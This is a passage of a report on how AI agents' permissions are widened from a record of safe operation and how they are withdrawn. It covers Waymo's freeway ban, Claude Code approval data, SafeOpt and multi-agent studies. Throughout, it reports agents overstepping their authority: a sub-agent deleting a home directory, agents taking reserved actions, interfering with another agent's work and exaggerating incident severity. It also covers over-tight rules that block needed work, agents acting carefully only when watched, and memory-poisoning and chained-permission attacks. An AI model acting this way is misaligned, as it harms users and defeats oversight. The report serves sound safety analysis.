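A single failure proves that the system is not flawless, so in the simplest version of the method it reduces the confidence to zero. Bishop and colleagues defend this rule for the early stages. If a car is supposed to have fewer than one serious accident in 100 million kilometres, an accident in the first 100,000 is a very strong warning.

Later on, even an acceptably safe system will sometimes fail. If a company can accept one failure in 10,000 actions, an agent that just meets this standard has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in its first 1,000 actions and a 50% chance in its first 7,000. An agent ten times worse has a 63% chance of failing in its first 1,000. If these are the only two possibilities, someone who was 90% confident of having the better agent should be only about 58% confident after at least one failure in the first 1,000 actions. Bishop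 and colleagues leave a full treatment of this middle period to future work.

With one failure in n actions, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. An agent that fails once in 300 actions therefore has a bound of 1.6%. It would need about 474 actions in total, with no further failures, to bring the bound back to 1%.

That calculation assumes that nobody changes the agent after the failure. Usually, the team tries to repair the cause, so part of the record describes a system that no longer exists. Bishop and colleagues warn that repairing a machine-learning system doesn't necessarily lower its failure rate. The rate may instead rise and fall from one repair to the next.

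### Waymo's permission to use freeways

California grants permission to driverless cars in stages. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means offering the cars to the public. It can also restrict a permit after granting it. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that on 11 November the department restricted Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing to exclude freeways.

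Waymo had a strong average record at the time. Waymo estimated that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, an 82% reduction (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). Those figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers.

Lewinsky reports in *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent research group, compared 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles in the same four cities. It also found that Waymo's cars did better, with 68% fewer crashes overall and 81% fewer injury crashes. The results varied by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives reductions of 76%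 in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, with Austin as an exception.

Waymo lost its freeway permission because of a different kind of failure. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). On another freeway, a car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) reports that the DMV had found "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite corrective actions. Waymo said nobody was hurt in the Route 101 incident and that there were no collisions.

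This could hardly have been predicted from an injury record, because a car that enters a closure without hitting anyone adds nothing to the count. Even if some of these mistakes caused injuries, the injury rate might barely change. Suppose one mile in 10,000 passes an active closure, the cars mishandle a tenth of those closures, and one mistake in 1,000 injures somebody. That adds one injury crash per 100 million miles. Waymo's figures imply about 68 injury crashes over that distance, so one more would be hard to notice.

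The Route 101 incident also shows why a count of miles can overstate the evidence. The 3/n rule treats every mile as a separate trial, but cars running the same software can all make the same mistake at the same closure. If none of them has met a closure, a thousand cars provide no more evidence about closures than one car does.

The ban may cause more injuries than it prevents if passengers switch to human drivers. Waymo's average record supports that concern, but nobody has published a comparison of how often humans and Waymo's cars enter closures. The people at risk there are road workers and police officers, who gain nothing from a lower crash rate elsewhere. The DMV also acted only after earlier corrections had failed, so it had reason to doubt that another would work.

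The California restriction removed only freeways from the trusted region and left most of Waymo's service in place. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the cars kept running on city streets. The restriction was the company's second halt to freeway rides in California that year, and Waymo then paused them in every other market too (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). To justify a return to freeways, Waymo needs evidence from construction closures, and another 100 million ordinary miles would provide very little of it.

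Companies have to report crashes but not the miles they drive, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. Ten crashes could be an excellent record or a terrible one, depending on the distance. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but outsiders can't calculate an average crash rate for most other companies.

### How users widen a coding agent's permissions

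A coding agent's user usually decides when it moves to the next stage, often without keeping any record, and no regulator is involved. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers a period when Claude Code asked for approval by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let every action run automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%.

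Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions (a turn is a stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping). Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. On this view, users still supervise an agent that has earned more permission.

Anthropic's internal data partly support this. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Employees therefore had reason to think the agent was more competent. But an agent can succeed at a task and still act unsafely, for example by fixing a bug and exposing a password in the same session.

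Users' stated or apparent reasons for interrupting the agent are less reassuring. The most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The next three were that users had enough help to continue alone, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed their requirements. None of these five reasons was to stop a dangerous action, although some corrections may have done so. So while the rise from 5% to 9% is good evidence that users pay attention to the work, it is weak evidence that they watch for harm.

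The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a more sceptical interpretation of the figures, noting that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Habit could produce the same pattern, since someone tired of approving harmless requests may switch them off without judging the risk. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, cites a 93% approval rate for individual prompts alongside the rise in automatic approval. Automatic approval mainly reduces the number of clicks for a user who would have said yes anyway.

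Anthropic mentions other explanations. Manual approval is the default for new users, so some of the rise may come from people discovering a setting they would have preferred from the beginning. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. The sample is another reason for doubt, because the heaviest users may have differed from the others from the start. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared had averaged about five a day.

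The 3/n rule gives a rough check on how much trust users' own experience could justify. After 50 clean sessions, the 95% upper bound on the chance of serious harm per session is 6%. New users who let everything run automatically must therefore have relied on something else, such as the agent's reputation or the low stakes of their work. After 750 clean sessions, the bound is 0.4%, which for someone who runs five sessions a day still allows an average of one serious failure every 50 days. These bounds hold only if users notice every failure, and they may not notice a leaked password.

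The study therefore can't show whether the change comes from earned trust or habit. A better test would be to see what users do after the agent causes damage. If their trust depends on the agent's record, they should return to manual approval, at least for that kind of action. Anthropic later decided to start most sessions in auto mode, which makes the question harder to study because users may now grant broad permission by leaving the settings alone.

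### Permissions that follow the record

Designers could replace such personal judgements with a rule that adjusts permission according to the record. The most developed proposals concern vehicles. A company could use Bishop and colleagues' formula to calculate each month how many cars it can add, but their examples use imaginary fleets. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes estimating reliability separately for each driving situation and updating each estimate as evidence arrives. Millions of safe miles on city streets would then not raise confidence in how a car handles freeway closures.

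A coding agent's record also needs to be separated by type of action. Suppose an agent has completed 1,000 actions without harm, of which ten were database migrations. The upper bound on its overall failure rate is 0.3%, but for migrations alone it is about 26%, so the team has almost no statistical reason to stop supervising them. However, if the team keeps a separate count for every combination of command, project and database, the counts will stay too small to justify granting more permission.

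Existing coding agents have cruder mechanisms. An allow rule can turn one approval into a lasting permission, which is a very short record to rely on. Claude Code and Codex also halt the agent after a series of denials. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose a session record, but it only takes permissions away.

A rule that grants permissions needs a definition of success. Approvals are a poor measure, because 300 approvals by a tired user could look like 300 safe actions. The rule should count outcomes that someone has checked.

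Nobody appears to have tested any of these mechanisms by giving some agents permissions that change with their record and others fixed permissions, then comparing the harm they cause and the work they complete. Until someone does, the case for adaptive permissions rests on calculations like those above and on experience with machines that change less often than language models do.

### When the old record stops applying

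All these calculations assume that the next stage resembles the last. Bishop and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that has driven only in summer, so its record can't be used to predict how it will perform in winter. The coding agent faces a similar change when it moves from test databases to the one that holds customer payments. The commands may be identical, but other programs depend on the data and a mistake does much more harm. The agent's record with test databases is then mainly a reason to begin the new stage, under supervision and with a new count.

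A record of safe operation can miss rare conditions even when the work stays the same. If a dangerous situation arises in one task out of 1,000, a record of 300 tasks has a 74% chance of not including it. If designers can anticipate the situation, such as a failed backup or an expired login, they can create it in a sandbox instead of waiting for it to occur.

A new model may also invalidate the record. Zhao and colleagues treat a retrained system, or the same system in a new environment, as having a new failure rate. In Anthropic's simulated tests described earlier, Claude Mythos 5.1 caused severe harm far less often than Claude Mythos 5, so neither model's record would have been a good guide to the other's behavior. Bishop and colleagues would let the old record count if there is convincing evidence that the new version is at least as safe. Collecting that evidence for a language model means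 repeating many of the earlier tests.

Removing a safeguard changes the system too. If a person approved every action during the first stage, the clean record measures the agent and the person together. Suppose the person stopped nine out of ten harmful actions, and 300 actions passed without harm. The 1% bound on the harm rate applies to the pair, and the agent alone could cause harm at ten times that rate. The team should count every harmful action the person blocked as a failure by the agent.

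A record of safe operation is hard to judge when some actions were blocked, because no one can see what those actions would have done. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes the same difficulty with a car's safety monitor. A safe outcome after the monitor brakes doesn't show that braking was necessary, so assessors have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise.

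Salako and Muhammad's main finding is that logs that omit the type of failure can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. In one example, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions, of which two are needless interventions and two are missed dangers. If the log lists only "four failures", the assessor can't tell how many were dangerous. A coding agent's log has the same gap if it records that a command failed but not whether the failure blocked work or destroyed it.

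Attacks aren't random trials either, because attackers look for inputs that make the agent fail. An agent with few permissions is hardly worth attacking, so its record may contain no attacks. Once it can move money or read customer data, it becomes a target, and its earlier record is almost no evidence of how it would cope.

The most serious problem is an agent that behaves differently when watched. Suppose one agent is always careful, and another is careful only when it expects someone to check its work. If the first stage is entirely supervised, both agents produce the same record, however long it is. The models in Anthropic's incidents give some reason for concern, since their behaviour depended partly on whether they believed their surroundings were real.

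Random checks can help reveal harm that an agent causes when it believes nobody will check. Suppose an agent causes harm on 1% of such actions, and reviewers later inspect a random 5% of them. In 10,000 of these actions it causes harm about 100 times, and the reviewers have only about a 0.6% chance of inspecting none of those cases. But if the agent can tell which actions they will inspect, it can behave well on those, and the reviewers may find no harm.

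## How does an error in the starting region spread?

A mistake in the starting region can go unnoticed through a long record of safe operation, and other permissions may come to depend on it. If designers wrongly count one action as safe, an extension rule can lead the agent to treat nearby actions as safe too, and a learning algorithm may have no way to reverse this. If the permission is saved, the agent can repeat the mistake thousands of times. It can also pass the permission to sub-agents, or combine the action with others that are harmless alone. Wrongly leaving out a safe action also has lasting effects, because it can stop a learner from improving or lead users to switch protections off.

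### From one speed to the next

The warehouse robot's designers set L to 1. If the lower bound on the gap at one speed is m metres, SafeOpt marks speeds up to m/L higher as safe. Suppose the lower bound is 0.3 m at 0.2 m/s, but the robot's sensor sits 10 cm inside its outer edge, so the real gap is only 0.2 m. SafeOpt then marks every speed up to 0.5 m/s as safe, although the real gap justifies only speeds up to 0.4 m/s.

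Overstating the margin m by e extends the trusted region by (m + e)/L instead of m/L, which adds a band of width e/L. A 10 cm error therefore adds 0.1 m/s when L = 1 and 0.2 m/s when L = 0.5. Assuming a smaller L lets a robot learn faster, but it also spreads the robot's mistakes further.

Some speeds in the band may be safe by luck. If the gap really shrinks by only half a metre for each extra metre per second, the robot still clears the shelf by 5 cm at 0.5 m/s. But the sensor overstates the gap by 10 cm at that speed too, so it reads 15 cm. With L still set to 1, the robot adds 0.15 m/s and tries 0.65 m/s, but it touches the shelf at 0.6 m/s.

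Overestimating the radius of the trusted region does more damage when there are more settings. With two settings, the region around a point is a disc, and using a radius of 0.3 instead of 0.2 makes its area 2.25 times as large. With seven settings, the same error makes the region's volume about 17 times as large. Confidence bounds that are too narrow also overstate the safety margin. Small errors can also grow when a robot copies demonstrations.

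### Starting actions that data cannot remove

The version of SafeOpt that Berkenkamp and colleagues use for their proof assumes that the starting actions are safe. After each trial, the algorithm calculates a new range for every action's safety score and keeps only the part that overlaps with all the earlier ranges. A starting action's first range is everything from zero upwards, so its lower bound cannot fall below zero, whatever the robot measures. The lower bounds for other actions cannot fall either, so an action that has joined the trusted region never leaves it.

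The proof that SafeOpt works relies on the region never shrinking. It shows that, after enough trials, either the region has grown or the remaining uncertainty is within the chosen tolerance. Because the list of actions is finite, the region can grow only a limited number of times, so SafeOpt must eventually find a near-best action. If the region could shrink, it might keep losing and regaining the same actions, and the argument would fail.

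Suppose S₀ includes an unsafe pair of gains with a true score of −0.1. After some flights, the model puts the score between −0.2 and 0.05, but the algorithm keeps only the range from 0 to 0.05. It therefore still treats the pair as safe and may fly with it again. If further flights narrow the model's range to between −0.15 and −0.05, that range no longer overlaps the one the algorithm kept, and the lower bound is undefined. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that every starting action is safe.

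The practical version, which the researchers used for their flights, recalculates the region from all the data in each round. With one safety constraint, the formula is

Sₙ = S₀ ∪ {a : l(a) ≥ 0},

where l(a) is the latest lower bound on the score of action a. An action that joined later drops out if new measurements push its bound below zero. A starting action stays, because the formula adds S₀ back every time. At least the mistake is less likely to spread to its neighbours, since poor measurements at the starting action lower the model's estimates for nearby actions too.

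Keeping S₀ guarantees that the algorithm always has something to try. Designers could instead let the algorithm remove actions from S₀ based on the data, but they would need a backup controller or a person to take over if the region became empty.

### One approval, thousands of commands

An allow rule also keeps an early judgement in force. A user who approves one Python command can save a rule that allows every command beginning with `python`, and then never sees the later commands. Python can run any code, including code that deletes or uploads files, so the rule covers almost anything the agent might do.

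Such rules are common. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had made an allow rule for shell commands. It says 5% allowed all shell commands and another 43% had rules for Python, Node and similar programs that amount to nearly the same thing. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that 62% of users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

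At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of the company's own Codex users allowed every command beginning with `python`. One user had permanently allowed a command that starts another Codex agent with its protections turned off. Both companies' figures count rules, so they measure how many people are exposed, not how many have been harmed.

Suppose the agent runs 2,000 more commands under a rule, and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of doing harm. The chance of at least one harmful command is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%.

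Some of that risk would remain without the rule, because a user who saw every prompt would also miss some harmful commands. If the user caught 13.6% of them, like the testers in Anthropic's study, the chance that at least one got through would still be 82%. With a reviewer that caught 89%, the chance would fall to about 20%. An allow rule therefore adds the most risk when it replaces a careful reviewer.

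### What sub-agents and memories inherit

A coding agent often splits a large job among sub-agents and passes its permissions to them. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sub-agents inherit the parent conversation's permission rules, though most have fewer tools. A rule that is too broad for the main agent may therefore also be too broad for its sub-agents.

Limits that the user states in words don't reach sub-agents as reliably. In July 2026, a user asked a Codex agent to clean up one project folder, and a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the behaviour and traced it to an agent with full file-system access, which the request had never authorised.

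To study the problem, Xu and colleagues wrote 600 simulated office tasks. In each one, the user wanted some work prepared but reserved certain actions for their own approval. For example, an agent might have to draft a referral letter while also having a tool that could fax it. Nobody attacked the agents. The researchers compared agents working alone or as equals with hierarchies in which supervisors handed out the work. These are the shares of tasks in which an agent took a reserved action:

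| Model | One agent alone | One level of supervisors | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.7% | 6.0% | 15.7% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 0.2% | 0.8% | 14.5% | 33.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.3% | 6.0% | 7.7% | 15.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% | 0.8% | 19.3% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.0% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.0% |

On average, the share rose from 2.7% with one level to 19.8% with three. Groups of eight equals had as many workers as the deepest hierarchy but stayed below 1% on average, so the number of agents doesn't explain the rise. But deeper hierarchies also involved more handoffs and more exposure to tools, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these from the effect of depth. Hierarchies finished 97.1% of tasks, compared with about 86% for groups of equals, which is a good reason to use them despite the risk.

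More than seven in ten of the lost limits were lost at the first handoff, when the lead agent restated the task. GPT-5.6 Sol weakened or dropped the user's limit in 44.7% of its team runs, but its sub-agents seldom acted on the omission. When Sol led and the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano did the work, agents in the hierarchies took reserved actions in 24.9% of tasks, compared with 1.0% for all-Sol teams and about 9% for all-Nano teams. Testing each model separately would not have revealed the mixed team's higher rate.

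Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, expect this kind of error to spread further as chains of agents get longer. Each agent carries out any instruction that doesn't break its own safety rules, so a slight misunderstanding at the start of the chain can reach the end unquestioned.

A permission wider than the job may also go unused until something draws attention to it. Companies tend to grant permissions by role and assign work by task, so agents on a shared system can often change one another's work. In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) put two agents in charge of separate software releases and gave each a tool that could cancel or restart the other's release. In one experiment with three models, Kanchi varied whether the agents were competing, whether their list of options included acting on the other's release, and whether the list stated the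 payoff.

No agent interfered when the list of options left out interfering, although the tool was available throughout. When the agents were competing and the list included both interfering and its payoff, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 runs, DeepSeek V3.2 in 48 and GLM-5 in 18. Kanchi designed the situation to reward interfering, so these aren't rates for ordinary work. But changing the list, which few people would treat as a security decision, was enough to make agents do harm with a permission they had previously left unused.

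An agent's memory can carry permissions into later tasks. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) describes how a stored login can give an agent access long after the user meant it to end, and how an old summary can override fresh evidence because the agent retrieves it more readily. For example, an agent might note that deleting files is fine in a throwaway project, then find the note months later while working on a real one. Deleting the original note may not help if the agent has copied it into a summary.

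Sub-agents can inherit these memories too. In *When Child Inherits*, Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) demonstrated attacks on a standard installation of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework. A new sub-agent could receive malicious instructions, outdated information or unintended rules from its parent's memory, and its copy of that memory could also become outdated after it started. The attacks worked with models from several companies, which suggests that the fault is in the framework rather than in any one model.

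### Harmful sequences of permitted actions

An agent can cause harm by using several permissions in sequence, even if each is reasonable on its own, as in the theft of private repositories described earlier. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "permission laundering" because every tool's own check passes.

Reviewing tools one at a time doesn't catch this. An assistant with 40 tools, like the GitHub assistant described earlier, needs 40 such reviews, but its tools form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. One tool that shouldn't be on the list can form a dangerous pair with any of the other 39.

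The order of actions also matters. An agent that reads a document and then sends an email may leak the document, which can't happen if it sends the email first. Shi and colleagues point out that a check limited to the next step can miss the danger in a harmless-looking first move, such as listing the files that a later command will delete.

### When the region is too small

An agent can keep wrongly excluding safe actions because it learns little about actions it never tries. This is why SafeOpt could get stuck on settings that made the robot arm less accurate than it could be. Mobile-phone engineers face the same problem when they tune antennas, since a single trial can take a day and a bad setting can leave people without coverage.

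*Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Castell Blasco and Bouton, 2026) proposes adding data from another antenna to a new antenna's model. The method finds an antenna that responded similarly when engineers adjusted a different setting, then copies ten of its data points. In one simulated run, this gave the search three separate safe areas. Overall, the method needed fewer trials than SafeOpt in the early stages.

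A poor match between antennas makes the borrowed data less useful. It could also do harm, because the data include safety measurements, and a setting that is safe for one antenna may not be safe for another. An attempt to restore safe settings that were wrongly excluded can then let in unsafe ones.

Users can make the same trade on a larger scale. Trębacz and colleagues describe how frequent approval requests lead some people to switch to Full Access, a mode in which the sandbox blocks nothing. Restricting one harmless download can therefore lead a user to let the agent make any connection.

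Anthropic reports a similar problem at the payroll company Gusto, where tiresome permission prompts were pushing engineers towards skipping the checks. Across Claude Code, 25% of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission checks. It isn't clear from that figure why users chose the mode, and some may have been working in a sandbox where skipping the checks was reasonable.

### Repairs with test results

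The best evidence on inherited permissions comes from Xu and colleagues, who tested two ways of keeping the user's limits in force. In the first, a separate agent reads the original request and writes a rule for each tool, saying whether it is allowed now, allowed after approval, or never allowed. A monitor outside the team checks every call against those rules. In the second, each agent passes the rules on with the work and may tighten but never loosen them.

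Checking against the original request reduced unauthorised actions with every set of models and lowered task completion by only 1.6 percentage points overall. Passing the rules along stopped unauthorised actions completely, but it blocked up to 54.5% of the calls the work required and cut completion by up to 36.3 points. The agents tightened the rules too much because they lacked information about what later agents would need. In the main tests, the software automatically approved every request for confirmation, so a careful user might have stopped some of the remaining unauthorised actions.

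Slight overcaution is enough to produce this effect. Suppose each agent passes on a needed permission nine times out of ten. After three handoffs, the permission survives 73% of the time, and a worker that needs four such permissions gets all of them only 28% of the time. False exclusions can therefore accumulate down a chain of agents, just as false inclusions can.

Software can also set the limit instead of relying on each agent's judgement. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Amazon in which a new agent can never start with more permissions than its parent has. A computer has checked the proof of this guarantee, but the proof doesn't show that the parent's permissions were right. If a person gives the first agent both private source code and unrestricted network access, the system allows it, and agents further down can receive both.

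Eisenach and colleagues tested how restricting agents' actions affected their performance on 37 programming tasks. Agents that could use only actions the system could undo or had limited in advance solved 27.0% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 41.7% when they had a shell. The experiment didn't measure how much harm the restriction prevented.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a system for preventing harmful combinations of actions. It records what an agent has done in a session and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden combination. Muruaga inserted the attacker's command straight after the agent's first legitimate one, so the result didn't depend on whether the model would have resisted. On the AgentDojo benchmark, successful data leaks fell from between 75% and 100% of cases to zero in all four areas of work. The agents' completion rate for legitimate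 work also fell, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another. The guarantee covers only combinations on the forbidden list, so any harmful pair missing from the list remains a false inclusion.

Jiang and colleagues attach the limit to the data instead. Each piece of information has a list of places it may go, and anything made from several pieces may go only to places on all of their lists. If a confidential report may go only to internal storage and a web page may go anywhere, a summary of the two may go only to internal storage. This method covers only data whose movements the system can follow, and someone still has to label the original data correctly.

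Enforcing the boundaries of each agent's job doesn't prevent all harm. In another of Kanchi's experiments, agents handled separate security incidents but shared the resources for resolving them. Kanchi tested two defences, a fixed check that compared actions with the agent's assignment and a second model that judged every action. Both blocked all attempts to interfere with the other agent's incident, and they cut its avoidable missed deadlines from 15 and 14 out of 40 runs to at most one. But neither defence detected when an agent gained priority by exaggerating the severity of its own incident, which it was authorised to edit.

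### Repairs without published tests

Several products already have ways to withdraw permissions, but nobody appears to have measured how much harm each method prevents. Claude Code's auto mode suspends very broad allow rules but doesn't delete them, so they apply again when the user switches to another mode. Someone who leaves auto mode to run one blocked command may also reactivate a forgotten rule that lets the agent run any Python program.

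Users can also revoke rules. According to Anthropic, a command in Claude Code lists every stored permission rule and the file it comes from, and a removed rule stops applying from the agent's next tool call. In earlier versions, the change took effect only after the agent finished its turn. Revocation depends on the user remembering to check the rules, and it can't reverse what the agent has already done.

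Revoking a permission is harder when several agents are at work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends interrupting the agents when a change occurs partway through a task, because a check at the start would miss it. Cai and colleagues propose numbering each version of shared memory so that a sub-agent can tell when its copy is out of date. They also suggest giving each sub-agent only the memories its role needs.

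Making rules expire would limit the damage from those that users forget. In the earlier example, a rule that lapsed after 100 commands would allow a 9.5% chance of harm before the user had to decide again, instead of 86% over 2,000 commands. But a user who renewed the rule 19 times without thinking would face the same 86% chance, so the renewal request would have to include new information, such as which commands the agent had run under the rule.

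Permissions could also lapse when conditions change. L3M does this for build files by tying a person's approval to the file's exact contents, so any edit cancels the approval. A coding agent could record which model and environment were in use when a user granted each permission, then suspend the permission if either changed.

There is good evidence that a new model can make an old permission more or less dangerous. In Kanchi's tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 refused to interfere in all 100 runs, while some older models did so in about nine out of ten. The mixed team in Xu and colleagues' study suggests that changing one agent's model may also affect other agents. Neither study tested whether suspending permissions after such a change would reduce harm, or how often it would interrupt safe work.

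Shi and colleagues propose adjusting permissions continuously. The system would divide its trust in the agent's information and intentions by the risk of the proposed action. It would allow the action if the ratio was high, refer it to the user if the ratio was middling, and block it if the ratio was low. An agent that had just read an untrusted web page would temporarily lose access to riskier actions. The hard part is measuring trust, since an overestimate would cause the same problem as the misplaced sensor on the warehouse robot.

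Teams also need to find everything that depended on a mistake. The practical version of SafeOpt recalculates its safe region from all the measurements after every trial, so correcting one measurement also corrects the conclusions drawn from it, except that the starting actions stay fixed. Allow rules and agents' memories are usually stored without the evidence behind them, so a team that discovers an early approval was wrong may have no way to tell which later rules, summaries or sub-agents relied on it. Ding and colleagues found that the 435 works they surveyed focused more on storing and retrieving information than on correcting or discarding it, and they call rollback the rarest capability.
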